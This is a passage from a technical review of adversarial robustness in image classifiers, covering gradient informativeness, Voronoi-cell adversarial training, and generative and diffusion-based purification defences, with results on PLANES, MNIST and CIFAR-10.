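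This agrees with the conjecture but is not a severe test of it. Kim and colleagues discarded attacks that failed to change the predicted class, because a vanishing gradient had probably stopped them. For a robust network, discarding failures also leaves mainly the images closest to its boundary, so the networks may have been compared on different images. In Shamir and colleagues' account, deeper dimples would also turn the gradient towards the data. Telling the two accounts apart would require measuring how the boundary runs between images.

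Gradients that look meaningful need not describe what the network uses, so Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gradients identify useful pixels. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the size of a network's gradient, replaced the top 10% to 90% with a constant, and trained new networks on the altered images. The more accuracy fell compared with removing random pixels, the better the gradient had identified useful ones. They also removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should do little harm. In nearly all settings, stronger adversarial training gave more informative gradients.

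It also gave lower accuracy on clean images, in a nearly unbroken trend. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, some of the tilt that adversarial training removes may therefore have been useful, which would make some of the adversarial examples type 1. The drop could also come from the networks' limited capacity or too little training data, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Replacing the balls with Voronoi cells

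Standard adversarial training constrains the network only within a ball around each training point, and on PLANES those balls fill very little of the tubular neighbourhood when the codimension is high. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced each ball with the training point's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to that point than to any other training point.

The cell of a point on one of the two squares in PLANES reaches halfway to the point's neighbours on the same square and halfway to the other square. In every other normal direction the cell has no limit, for the same reason that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust there, whereas the ball ends at a distance of 1 in every direction. Cells are also small where the classes are close together and large where they are far apart, so nobody has to choose ε in advance.

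Finding the worst input in a cell is harder than in a ball. In L2 the cell is convex, so an attacker can project back onto it after each step by solving a standard optimisation problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used a faster attack that follows the gradient and stops when the next step would leave the cell. To test for this, they checked only the ten nearest training points from each other class. Training points of the same class don't limit the attack, because moving among images with the same label doesn't harm the method.

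| Dataset | Attack norm | Ball-based adversarial training | Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | L2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | L2 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.29 | 0.29 |

As before, the scores average accuracy under attack over perturbation sizes. On PLANES, the cells raise the score by 0.05 at both codimension 10 and codimension 500, so it still drops by 0.07 between them. The cells together fill the whole neighbourhood, so they should have removed this drop if it came from the balls covering a shrinking share of the neighbourhood. Either the shortcut attack misses errors inside the cells, or training can't remove all the small tilts the attack finds.

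On MNIST, the two networks performed nearly equally for perturbations of up to 0.3, the size used to train the ball-based network. At 0.4, the cell-based network kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for the ball-based network. Part of this gap comes from limiting the ball-based training to 0.3. A ball-based network trained for 150 epochs with a limit of 0.4 scored 0.76 overall, although it was less robust than both other networks to perturbations below 0.3.

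On CIFAR-10, training with whole cells made the network more robust to large perturbations but less accurate on clean images, and the scores were equal. The likely reason is that 50,000 training images are far too few for the cells to match the classes. A nearest neighbour classifier on raw pixels gets more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so more than half of them lie in the cell of a training image from a different class. Training with whole cells therefore trains the network on wrong labels for many ordinary images.

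The evaluation used only two gradient attacks, one single-step and one multi-step. Both follow the gradient of the loss, which is a poor guide if it is almost zero near the data. The MNIST result in particular would need testing with attacks that don't rely on the gradient.

### Moving inputs back to the manifold

A projection defence changes the input and leaves the classifier as it is. A generative model replaces the image with the closest one it can produce, either by encoding and decoding the image or by searching for the code whose output is nearest. The classifier then labels the replacement. If the model's outputs matched the data manifold exactly, this step would remove the part of a small perturbation that is normal to the manifold and leave only the tangent part.

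Early versions such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both published in 2018, relied on generative models, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated this kind of defence the same year. These defences had resisted gradient attacks partly because the attacker could not compute a useful gradient through the projection. But a projection returns almost the same image, so an attacker can treat it as changing nothing and use the classifier's gradient instead. Kindermans and Staats conclude that the idea behind these defences is sound and that they failed in practice because learning a high-quality manifold is extremely difficult.

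Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder supports this view. Its projection was so coarse that it moved CIFAR-10 images further than their distance to the classifier's decision boundary, which is a larger change than the attack makes.

Even an exact projection can enlarge the tangential part of a perturbation if the manifold curves sharply. On a circle of radius 1, an attacker could move the point (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.1). The tangential part of this move is only 0.1 long, but the nearest point on the circle is now an eighth of a turn away. An increase this large occurs only when the perturbation is nearly as long as the radius of curvature, and nobody knows that radius for photographs.

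Most recent work on projection uses diffusion models, which are generators trained to remove noise from images. Diffusion purification, introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model. The noise alone doesn't hide the perturbation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per coordinate and the perturbation has a length of 1.74, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images still differ by about seven standard deviations along the line between them. Whether the perturbation survives therefore depends on the diffusion model, so the defence needs that model, rather than the classifier, to be insensitive to off-manifold directions.

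The first evaluations reported high accuracy under attack. Later evaluations computed the gradient through the whole denoising process, averaged it over the random noise, and found considerably lower accuracy. Researchers were still publishing stronger attacks on these defences in 2025, so their robustness remains in dispute. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation because the diffusion model must run on every image.

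### The errors that remain along the data

An attacker who can only move along the data still has some room. Suppose again that a CIFAR-10 network had no normal gradient and an average L2 distance of 1.87 to its boundary. To convert this to an L-infinity distance, assume that the entries of its input gradient are spread like a normal distribution. The L2 distance is then about 44 times the L-infinity one, which comes to 0.042, or 10.8 steps out of 255. The average image would survive the usual limit of 8 steps, but many images with a shorter than average distance would not. Controlling the normal directions perfectly would thus probably leave a substantial error rate under the standard L-infinity attack. (The true figure could be higher, since many of the autoencoder's tangent directions may actually lead off the manifold.)

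The starting-weight experiments support the same conclusion, because robustness along the subspace hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained networks resisted pixel attacks much better than ordinary networks did, but they were still vulnerable to attacks through a generator, although those attacks made larger changes to the images.

On the drawings of curves, where the manifold and the labels are known, constraining attacks to the manifold leaves much less vulnerability. Attacks through the drawing program mostly produced images close to the true boundary between crossing and non-crossing curves. On average, these images were closer to the boundary than ordinary images but further from it than ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats connect this with Fawzi and colleagues' theorem that any classifier with some test error also has correctly classified inputs close to its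 errors. If the test errors cluster at the true boundary, the on-manifold adversarial examples should lie a little further from it, as they did.

A few of the remaining errors were not excusable in this way, because the images were well away from the true boundary and the network still misclassified them after a small change. Kindermans and Staats leave open whether non-robust features cause these errors. They suggest altering the dataset so that researchers can add or remove such features and study them separately.
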